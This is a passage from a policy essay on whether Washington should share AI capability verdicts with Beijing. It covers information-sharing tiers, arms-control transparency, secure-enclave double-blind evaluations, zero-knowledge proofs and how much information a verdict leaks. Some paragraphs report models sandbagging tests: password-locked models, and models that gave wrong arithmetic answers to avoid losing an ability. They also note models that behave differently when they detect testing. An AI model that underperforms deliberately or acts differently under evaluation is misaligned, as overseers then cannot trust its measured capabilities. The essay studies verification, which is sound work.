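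OpenAI's o1 is a more recent example. In September 2024 the company released a preview of this language model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published its scores and said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for good answers. It also showed that the model did better with more training and more time to work on a problem. But it did not publish the training details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. Google followed in December, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which by DeepSeek's own figures roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

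Four months is very fast, and an opponent of sharing could reasonably cite it. But DeepSeek had a head start, and it got more from OpenAI than a summary of results.

| | Soviet atomic bomb | DeepSeek's R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Work already under way | Uranium committee from 1940 | A paper of February 2024 with the learning algorithm later used for R1 |
| Proof that it worked | Hiroshima | o1's scores, and a model anyone could try |
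| Published detail | The production routes in the Smyth Report | OpenAI's general account of its approach |
| Stolen or allegedly copied detail | Bomb designs from spies | Output of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI; DeepSeek denied using it deliberately |
| Time from proof to a comparable result | Four years | Four months |

Neither case isolates the effect of knowing only that something works. Both followers had begun before they knew that it worked, and both had some idea of which approach to take. Chinese engineers would learn from the Northgate verdict that a model can break into small utilities, but not whether a larger model, better training data or better tools made this possible. A cyber unit also doesn't need an American warning to think of attacking a water utility. The argument from proof is much stronger for a capability that nobody expected, or one that the rival had tried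 to build and given up on. Washington could describe such a danger more broadly, or wait until Northgate had released the model and outsiders could test it themselves, though waiting would make the warning less useful.

### What even allies might not receive

Timing is central to Thurnherr's proposal. She considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should share with an international network of similar institutes. (The American one has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) For each kind of information she asks whether it is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. Her answers produce three tiers:

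- "No Brainers", which the institutes should share by default, include definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software and lessons about running an institute.
- The "Gray Area", which they should decide case by case, includes detailed testing methods, forecasts of future capabilities and the results of tests on models that companies have already deployed.
- "High Trust" information, which they should not share with the network by default, includes results before deployment, access to unreleased models, secrets such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

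The Northgate verdict concerns an unreleased model, so it would fall into the most restricted tier. Thurnherr gives two reasons for withholding such results. Companies may stop cooperating with an institute that passes on commercially valuable information, and geopolitical competitors could use the information to erode the British or American lead. Detailed incident reports could also reveal weaknesses in a company's security and help someone steal its models. If these are reasons not to send the information to Japan or France by default, they look like better reasons not to send it to China. Thurnherr worries that a rival might obtain a result through a leak, but sanitized sharing would give the result to the rival directly.

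Her tiers also conflict with the assumption that results are safer to share than methods. Detailed testing methods are in the "Gray Area", one tier below results from unreleased models. A method can help other institutes test their own models, while an early result is about a product that competitors have not yet seen. Once the company deploys the model, the result moves down a tier.

Defenders of sharing can reply that a verdict contains much less than a full set of results. Thurnherr treats results as one broad category and says later work should divide it, because results on some subjects are more sensitive than others. She also says the institutes could perhaps share less detailed incident reports, so her objection might not apply to a summary of the Hugging Face break-in that omits the security flaws.

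The comparison between friends and rivals is also weaker than it looks because the reasons for sharing are different. Thurnherr wants the network to build agreement on standards, trust between members and capacity for more research, and she isn't discussing how to stop a military crisis. Japan is unlikely to mistake an American AI accident for an attack, but China might. China therefore has a stronger claim than Japan to a message saying that nobody ordered the accident, but a much weaker claim to early results that would mainly help it judge American progress.

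Sharing verdicts could also make companies less willing to have their models tested, which neither reply addresses. American developers let the government test their models under agreements, and some are already cautious about China. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. Access to a model reveals far more than a verdict on it, but a developer that expected the US government to share its verdicts with China might submit models later or stop submitting them. The government would then know less about dangerous models and have less to share. Thurnherr notes that the companies' goodwill would matter less if the institutes gained more power to compel them to hand over information.

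### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when both sides would be better off agreeing to limits. They answer that each state needs to be able to catch the other cheating, but inspections good enough to do so may also reveal other military secrets.

Their model has one state that might build weapons and another that might monitor it. In a simplified version, suppose that the first state promises not to build a new missile, and that keeping the promise leaves it 10 points better off than having no deal. Cheating costs 2 points and has a 20 per cent chance of producing the missile before the other side can react, which would leave the state 40 points better off than no deal. If the attempt fails, it still keeps its 10 points unless inspectors catch it, in which case the deal ends and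 it gets nothing. If p is the chance that they catch it, cheating is worth

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × (1 − p) × 10 − 2 = 14 − 8p.

Honesty is worth 10, so the state will keep its promise only if p is at least one half. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The detection rate also has an upper limit. The more inspectors see, the more they learn about bases, stocks and defences, and beyond some point the monitoring state would gain more by using this knowledge to attack or arm than by keeping the deal. If that point is 70 per cent, the two states can agree on inspections that catch cheating between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. If it is 40 per cent, any inspections good enough for one state are too dangerous for the other, and they make no deal.

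Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq in the 1990s. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that hid the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office was responsible for his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took Iraq's obstruction of the visits as a sign that it still had weapons to hide, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

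Britain in the early 1930s is a closer parallel to China. The Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would show that some British stocks had fallen dangerously low. It thought the shortage was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know about it. A Chinese government that feared exposing a lag in AI would have a similar reason to stay silent.

Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reporting, like inspections, as a form of monitoring, and warn that such reporting "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". If Beijing reported that an AI agent had shut down a hospital through its scheduling software, for example, American hackers would learn of a possible weakness in other Chinese hospitals. An exchange of reports can therefore reveal too much even if it doesn't limit anyone's weapons.

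Warnings, however, don't have to reveal enough for one side to catch the other cheating, because the United States and China have not promised through the incident channel to stop building anything. A government can send one sentence about an escaped model, and the other side can benefit without learning anything else. So little information would usually be useless under an arms treaty. Coe and Vaynman's model is therefore a good reason to keep reports short, but it doesn't show that exchanging warnings is impossible.

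A government still has to disclose some minimum of information if it wants to reassure its rival rather than warn it, or if the exchange leads to limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a staged plan in which the two countries open secure communication channels and exchange information voluntarily, then move to commitments and verified limits. A government that opposes such limits may refuse even a harmless exchange because it could lead to them. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" in November makes this less hypothetical than it was in September.

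Coe and Vaynman do not think the trade-off is always severe. A third party can inspect everything and report only whether a state is complying. But both sides must trust it to report honestly and to keep out spies, and the Iraqi case shows how that can fail. States can also design the monitoring to collect less. The first negotiations on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, stalled over an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time. In the second round, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at just one production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their military resisted inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect its strength. Some of the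 secrecy around AI incidents may have the same cause.

A verdict, like the reading from that sensor, gives only a yes or no. But the Americans had designed the sensor and could watch what it measured. Beijing would get the Northgate verdict from the American government and could not check how the evaluators had reached it.

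## The case for results that the other side can verify

A verdict that Beijing cannot check might be wrong because Washington is lying, because Northgate's evaluators tested the model badly, or because the model did worse in the test than it would in real use. A model might underperform because its developer trained it to or because it detected that it was being tested. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, and say that self-reported test results provide "very little confidence" on their own. They and others want tests whose results both sides can check while the model and the questions stay hidden.

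These doubts matter most when the report is reassuring. Suppose that Beijing thinks it 50 per cent likely that Northgate's model can break into water utilities, and Washington then reports that the model did not cross the threshold. Suppose also that if the model did have the ability, there would still be a 60 per cent chance of such a report: 30 points for lying, 20 for weak elicitation and 10 for a model that underperformed. Beijing's estimate should then fall only to

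(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5 per cent.

A procedure that ruled out lying would bring it down to 23 per cent.

Researchers have seen models underperform in tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A little extra training on good examples was often enough to restore the ability, so an evaluator who can retrain the model is more likely to detect this kind of underperformance than one who can only send it questions. Models can also underperform without anyone planning it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2024 that some models deliberately gave wrong answers in an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developer to remove the ability.

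### How a double-blind evaluation works

Someone who wants to test a company's secret model usually has to either send the questions to the company, which could then train on them, or ask for a copy of the model, which the company will almost certainly refuse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides' privacy, and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly.

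*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make results verifiable while withholding methods. The test runs in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a chip. The computer's owner cannot read the enclave's contents, and the enclave can prove what software it runs.

Engineers call this proof "attestation." The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software) of each layer of its software and signs the results. Each participant can build the same software from public source code, compute the hashes and compare them with the signed ones. If they match, the participant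 knows what the enclave is running, as long as the manufacturer's keys are safe. The lowest layers are closed source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

If Chinese evaluators tested Northgate's model this way, the test would run as follows:

1. Northgate prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The Chinese evaluators prepare their questions and scoring code.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
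3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy model or dummy questions, so that the other can make sure its code will work.
5. Each side encrypts its real material and uploads it. Only the enclave can decrypt it.
6. Each side reads the other's code, with the secret passages blacked out, and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
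7. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result, such as a total score, to one side or both. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

In the sixth step, each side has to approve code it cannot fully read. Trask and colleagues propose limiting the hidden passages to functions from an agreed list, which do calculations and cannot send anything out of the enclave. The Chinese evaluators would then know that Northgate's hidden code could not send their questions out of the enclave. They still could not be sure that it ran the model properly, because code that spoils the model's answers to hacking questions also needs only calculations.

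*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy in which the enclave publishes a hash of the model it tested. Customers who later use the model through another enclave can confirm that it is the same one, so if Northgate spoiled its model for the test, it would have to sell the spoiled version.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, first tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used only five rows of a biology dataset and GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's own. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but moving the files and running the test took just over one minute. The evaluators could see the model's whole architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft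 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the organizations had not used the enclave to protect anything confidential.

Google DeepMind announced a more serious trial in August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered dangers including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own secret prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such protection would be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

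The arrangement hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators. This was an advance on 2024, but it was less strict than the seven steps suggest. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the team found too hard to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI staff also decrypted and graded the model's individual responses, whereas the general scheme releases only a total. Trask and colleagues did not publish any scores.

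AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, presumably because it did not expect Google to cheat. A Chinese ministry testing an American model would have much more reason to object, and Washington might not want Chinese officials to read individual responses.

The AILuminate prompts also need only written answers, whereas Northgate's model has to break into mock networks, so the enclave would have to contain the networks and the hacking tools as well. A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 H100s just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues give clusters of many chips as the next milestone.

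The computing cost should be manageable. Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) to run a small model in an enclave on ordinary processors, compared with 12 cents on a graphics chip without an enclave. But Trask and colleagues put the overhead of an enclave on the H100, a graphics chip, at less than 5 per cent. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck. Both would surely take longer between Washington and Beijing.

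### Proofs that do not depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof rests on mathematics, so it doesn't matter who made the chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs for test results on small models. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to one model. It then runs the model on the test questions and generates a proof that a model with that hash produced each answer. A further proof can confirm the total score without disclosing the answers. The process keeps the weights secret but reveals the general type of model.

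The questions do not stay secret, because the developer has to run the model on them. Chinese evaluators could keep Northgate from training on the 40 mock networks before the test by sending them only after Northgate published its hash, but they would need new networks for the next test. They could also keep the networks on their own computers and let the model attack from outside, but then they would see each command the American model used to break in.

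These proofs are slow to produce because the prover has to rewrite the model's arithmetic as equations and account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Checking a proof takes seconds at most.

The computing time needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. According to *Sable* (2026), zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, while a newer system, FlashProve, takes 0.56, partly because it runs on better hardware. Suppose that Northgate's model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and processes 4 million tokens while attacking the 40 networks. Proving the whole test would keep one chip busy for 140 days at zkLLM's rate and about two and a half days at FlashProve's. The actual time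 would be longer, because FlashProve was measured on short texts and an agent's record of its own work is long, but a government could still afford the computing.

The proof's scope may be a bigger problem than the computation it requires. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that systems like FlashProve prove the behaviour of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, which drifts away from the real model over long texts. An agent working on a network produces long texts of this kind.

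Song's own system checks random samples of the real computation instead. It would catch a company that secretly served a cheaper model, but on its default settings it would accept a response in which just under half of the tokens broke the agreed rules. A state could make its model fail a hacking test with far fewer rule-breaking tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another shortcut, a proof that takes milliseconds where zkLLM's took 388 seconds. But each proof discloses some of the model's weights, and a rival could collect them.

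For rivals, the most useful variant may be one that lets an auditor choose the questions after the developer has committed to a model. Xia and colleagues report in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that this takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. They estimated the time for a full audit by adding up separate measurements of each operation on synthetic data.

### How inspectors check a warhead without seeing it

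Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Before a country dismantles a warhead, an inspector wants to confirm that the container holds a real one, but the warhead's radiation would reveal its design.

One solution is an information barrier. A detector and a computer sit inside a sealed box, and the inspector sees only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002. The computer would check, for example, whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum.

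An information barrier does the same job as an enclave and has the same weakness. The host fears that the box contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector fears that it contains a hidden switch that turns the light green. Britain and Norway tried to address this by designing a box together from simple parts. The two sides can also make several copies and let the inspectors pick some to take apart. These checks work for a radiation detector, but they are harder to apply to an AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and comes from a manufacturer that keeps much of the design secret.

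Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a different method in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), which removes the need to hide the reading. The inspector fires neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors that the host has preloaded with secret counts. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 600 counts at one detector and 250 at another. The host preloads them with 400 and 750, so a genuine warhead brings both to 1,000 and the picture is blank apart from random noise. A fake that adds only 450 counts at the first detector brings it to 850, which the inspector can see is too low.

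The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on a warhead already accepted as genuine and which to use on the object under test. A host that falsifies one set is caught half the time, and has only a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection over five rounds. In 2016, a team that included Glaser and Goldston successfully tested the method on metal cubes.

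An AI model is harder to verify than a warhead. Inspectors can take their reference warhead from a deployed missile, which very likely carries a real one. A hash identifies a model, but nobody in Beijing could tell whether that model was Northgate's best or a weaker copy made for the inspection. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, whereas plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present.

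### Whose hardware would both sides trust?

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud provider could read an enclave's secrets or fake its result with the chip maker's help, so users have to trust the two not to collude. In the 2026 pilot, Google ran the cloud, Intel made the processor and Nvidia made the graphics chip. To AVERI these were companies with separate interests, but Beijing would see three American companies that Washington could pressure at the same time. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but a government with that suspicion is unlikely to accept Nvidia's signature on a test result.

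Chinese chips would only reverse the problem. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe, but they warn that a single compromised enclave could then leak everything. If an American and a Chinese enclave each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that both results were false would fall to 1 per cent, but the chance of a leak would rise to 19 per cent. The risk is greater between rivals, because Northgate's weights would be inside a Chinese chip.

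Scher and Thiergart also note that Nvidia did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a state that hosts the machine can take as long as it likes to attack it.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The design would be public so experts from both countries could examine it, and the case would erase its keys if anyone tried to open it. Both governments would have to monitor the device's manufacture. Petrie and colleagues hope it could act as the neutral third party that the two governments are unlikely to find elsewhere, but they expect early versions to be less secure.

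Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare this kind of device with other methods. They think states could probably get around chip features and monitoring devices until there has been much more research, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could provide some assurance with little preparation. Combined with the later pilots and Scher and Thiergart's survey, their work suggests roughly this picture:

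| Method | How ready it is | Main problem between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Could start soon | Works only if insiders know and are willing to talk |
| Foreign inspectors who watch the test | Needs no new technology | Inspectors may see secrets |
| Test in a secure enclave | Piloted between organizations that were cooperating | One side's companies made the chip |
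| Zero-knowledge proof | Works, but slowly | The developer sees the questions |
| Monitoring devices that both sides have vetted | Needs research and manufacturing | Neither side has tested them against a determined state |

Scher and Thiergart considered secure testing "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, and the 2026 pilot supports their view. They also warned that if existing chips had flaws nobody could repair, states might need several years to get hardware they could rely on. The pilot did not address this risk, since nobody involved was trying to break the enclave.

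### What a verified result leaves open

An enclave can confirm that a particular test ran on a particular model, but not that the test was any good. If the Chinese evaluators skipped elicitation, both governments would hold a genuine, signed result that wrongly put the Northgate model well below the threshold.

The evaluators could try to do the elicitation themselves by retraining a copy of the model inside the enclave, but Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be complicated to specify which code to approve and what the evaluators may learn. Northgate could supply its own techniques as hidden code, but a developer that wants a low score has no reason to supply its best ones. Scher and Thiergart think that for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that elicitation was adequate. Petrie and colleagues say their device might be able to confirm that nobody had trained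 a model to underperform, but that this would be very hard without exposing the training.

Weak elicitation can't produce a false alarm, though, so verification is most conclusive for warnings, where Beijing already had less reason to suspect a lie. Verification also helps with reassurances, but in the earlier example Beijing would still face a 23 per cent chance that the model was dangerous.

China would also want to know that Northgate had no stronger model. Baker and colleagues distinguish checks on the computing that a state declares from checks for computing that it hides. A double-blind test is the first kind. To rule out a secret model, China would need to account for America's large data centres and look for hidden ones, which is far more intrusive than anything the two governments have discussed in public. Intelligence agencies might notice a much stronger model from its effects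 on the economy or the armed forces. But Scher and Thiergart single out cyber operations, the subject of the Northgate test, as a use that may be difficult to detect.

None of these methods does much to verify incident summaries. An enclave test measures what a model can do under set conditions, whereas an incident summary describes a past event, perhaps on computers that kept no reliable record. Baker and colleagues envisage chips that log their own activity for confidential analysis, which might eventually let a government support its account of an accident. Until then, the recipient would have to rely on its own investigators and on witnesses.

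Verification also reveals more to a rival, which can plan around a result it knows to be true. An American government worried about disclosing how capable its most advanced AI systems are might prefer to send Beijing a result that Beijing only partly believes.

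## How much a pass-or-fail result reveals about a rival's capabilities

How much that government gives away depends on what Beijing already expects. A verdict that the Northgate model can break into water utilities barely changes Chinese officials' picture of American AI if they were already nearly sure of it, but it is a big surprise if they thought it unlikely. Information theory can quantify this difference. The calculations here use invented probabilities for illustration. They suggest that one verdict reveals little about how advanced a country's AI is, but that a series of dated verdicts reveals a good deal more.

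### The information in one verdict

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An outcome that the recipient thought had probability p carries −log2 p bits when it happens, so a coin that lands heads carries 1 bit. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance carries 3.3 bits. Before the verdict arrives, its expected information is the average over the two possible outcomes:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),

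where p is the chance the recipient gives to "crossed".

| Chance Beijing gave to "crossed" | Bits if the model crossed | Bits if it did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |

A pass-or-fail result conveys at most 1 bit of information on average. The more Beijing expects a result, the less Washington reveals by reporting it, but also the less Beijing needs the report.

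Suppose that Beijing divides the possible strength of the best American model into 16 levels and thinks each equally likely. A pass-or-fail result on one threshold at the midpoint provides 1 bit of information and leaves 8 possible levels. Results on three evenly spaced thresholds leave 4. Together, the three results provide only 2 bits, because a model that crosses the highest threshold has also crossed the other two.

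Beijing would learn faster if it could choose each threshold after seeing the previous answer. It could ask about the midpoint, then about the middle of whichever half remained, and after four answers it would know the exact level. A fixed list of thresholds therefore reveals less than a channel in which each side can question the other.

Real pass-or-fail results reveal less than error-free ones would, because tests can miss abilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a test as an estimate of a lower bound on what AI systems can do. If a rival's model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, an error-free result provides 1 bit of information. If the evaluators miss a real ability one time in five but make no other errors, a report of "not crossed" leaves a one-in-six chance that the model is above the threshold, and the average information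 falls to 0.61 bits.

Northgate's exact score would reveal more than a pass-or-fail result. A test on 40 networks has 41 possible scores, so the score could carry up to 5.4 bits, although with a margin of error of 15 percentage points, the difference between 26 and 27 means almost nothing.

### How verdicts add up

Suppose that American models cross the first of the three thresholds in January and the second in September. They have climbed about four levels in eight months, so Chinese planners can estimate that they will cross the third the following May. They could not have inferred this pace from either result alone. The estimate is still rough, because a model may clear a threshold by a wide margin and evaluators may not have tested every model along the way.

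CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has shown how much one can learn from a large number of passes and failures. Its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro borrows a method from school testing, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated each θ from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. It rated DeepSeek's model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the DeepSeek model should succeed about 7 per cent of the time. CAISI also put the gap between the leading Chinese and American models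 at roughly eight months.

A government that sent its rival one verdict a quarter would need years to reveal that much data. Even a full set of scores can be too small for a good estimate. When CAISI assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it had results from a single set of 41 tasks, and the margin of error was wider than for the other models.

### What totals and silences give away

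A recipient can sometimes work out an individual developer's result by comparing two aggregated findings, even though aggregation is meant to protect developers. For example, Washington might report in spring that three of five American developers have crossed a threshold, and in autumn that four of six have. If Beijing knows which company joined the tests, and nothing has changed at the other five, it can infer that the new company has crossed the threshold. Washington could prevent this by keeping the group fixed or by adding several companies at once.

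A single total can also reveal something about a named company. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes as a key think tank under China's industry ministry, released safety evaluations of 15 models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT classed one model as "controllable risk", three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high, and it anonymized most of the results. Only four models fell into the two safest classes, so even if all four were Alibaba's, at least five of its nine models must have been medium or high risk. From the totals alone, either of DeepSeek's two models could have been in any class.

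Beijing would also learn from silence if Washington reported only crossings. Suppose that Beijing thinks it 50 per cent likely that an American model will cross a threshold in a given quarter, and that Washington reports four crossings in five. If the quarter ends without a message, Beijing's estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17 per cent.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made an argument, usually called the unravelling result, about sellers who can prove how good their product is or say nothing, but cannot lie. Suppose four AI developers have safety records that deserve marks of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all four stay silent, customers assume each deserves the average, 2.5, so the two best developers gain by publishing their marks. Customers then assume that the silent ones average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the worst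 developer stays silent, and customers can infer that its mark is 1.

Between rival states, unravelling would probably stop early. A government can lie about a test, at least until both sides have something like the secure enclaves that Google DeepMind piloted. The recipient also has to know that a result exists, and a ministry that never ran the test has no result to hide. Nor is it clear which result a government would want to show, because one official may see a dangerous model as a safety failure and another may see it as a sign of strength. Beijing could still take a missing report as a sign that Washington is hiding something. The two governments could limit this by agreeing which subjects the channel does not cover. If it excludes tests for biological weapons, Beijing learns nothing when Washington doesn't report one.

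### Ways to blur a result

A sender can make a pass-or-fail result less revealing by using coarser thresholds, delaying the report, pooling results or adding random errors, but each of these also makes the warning less useful.

If only the top 2 of the 16 levels crossed the threshold, the answer would usually be "no", and the average information would fall to 0.54 bits. A "yes" would carry 3 bits, but it would come too late for anyone who wanted to prepare for a weaker model. Vaguer wording also reveals less, but it makes the warning less useful. If Washington said only that a model could help attack "infrastructure", Beijing would not know whether American models were good at breaking into water utilities or hospitals, and Chinese officials would not know which to check first.

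Delaying a result makes it less revealing because models go out of date. If American models are eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated, and Washington holds back a result for eight months, the best Chinese models may have the same ability by the time Beijing sees it. In some fields, a warning is useful for less time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. A four-month delay could therefore leave Beijing with no advance warning. A rival that knows the rate of progress can also work out roughly where American models are now, so delay hides less than it seems to.

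Pooling results protects companies much better than it protects countries. Suppose that each of five American developers has an even and independent chance of having crossed the threshold. There is then a 97 per cent chance that at least one has, so a report on whether any has crossed carries only 0.2 bits on average, and a positive report does not identify the company. But a rival that cares about the American capability frontier only needs to know that at least one company has crossed. Adding Chinese models to the pool would not help. If Beijing knew that no Chinese model had crossed, and a neutral body announced that at least one of the two countries had, Beijing could infer that an American model had.

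The last method is to randomise whether the report is true. If a random device reverses one verdict in four and both sides know this, the report carries only 0.19 bits at p = 0.5, but it is also a poor warning. If Beijing had thought a crossing 10 per cent likely, a report of "crossed" should raise that to just 25 per cent, so three in four such reports would be false. The device would also report a quarter of real crossings as "not crossed".

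Computer scientists have a strict version of this idea called differential privacy, which requires that changing one participant's data shift the probability of any published answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means better protection. If one verdict in four is reversed at random, a report of "crossed" has a 75 per cent chance if the model crossed and a 25 per cent chance if it did not, a factor of 3, so ε is about 1.1. The method suits a census because random errors large enough to hide one household barely affect a count of millions. With the same protection, a count of American developers that had crossed would also be off by about one on average, but there are so few developers that this error matters, and "four of nine" could easily come out as three or five.

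Repeating a report also cancels out much of the noise. If Washington reported the same result five times, randomizing the error afresh each time, Beijing could take the majority answer and be right 90 per cent of the time. To prevent this, Washington would have to randomize once and give the same answer in every later report. It would also have to persuade Chinese officials that a false alarm came from the agreed random device and not from a decision to mislead them, which seems hard to do through a channel for emergencies.

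### Why bits do not measure strategic value

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information on average. By comparison, the instruction "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance, takes up 144 bits as ordinary text, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up trillions. The verdict's small size doesn't show that it is harmless, because a bit count ignores what the information is about. A verdict on whether a model can win a school mathematics contest carries as many bits as the Northgate verdict if both were equally uncertain beforehand.

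The news matters only if it changes a decision. The Chinese cyber unit that would give up 30 points for a chance at 100 goes ahead once it believes its chance of success is above 30 per cent. A hint that raises its estimate from 25 to 35 per cent is enough to start the project. Strong evidence that raises it from 35 to 95 per cent carries far more information but does not change the decision, because the unit was already going to build the model.

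A state can also benefit from a rival learning its pass-or-fail result. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders who overestimate how close a competitor is may take risks that make catastrophe more likely. It gives the example of the American shock over DeepSeek, which included talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a sharp fall in technology shares, although later analysis suggested that existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. If Beijing wrongly believed that an American company was about to automate its own research, Washington might want to tell it that no model had crossed that threshold, though this would help only if Beijing believed the message.

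### What American companies and British testers already publish

A private verdict can be expected to reveal little if the result is already on a company's website. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model, still unreleased, met the threshold. If a Chinese analyst had put the chance of this at 80 per cent after the August statement, the September verdict carried 0.32 bits.

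OpenAI's threshold has two alternative conditions. The model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. *Path to Astra* also gives details that sanitized sharing would remove:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
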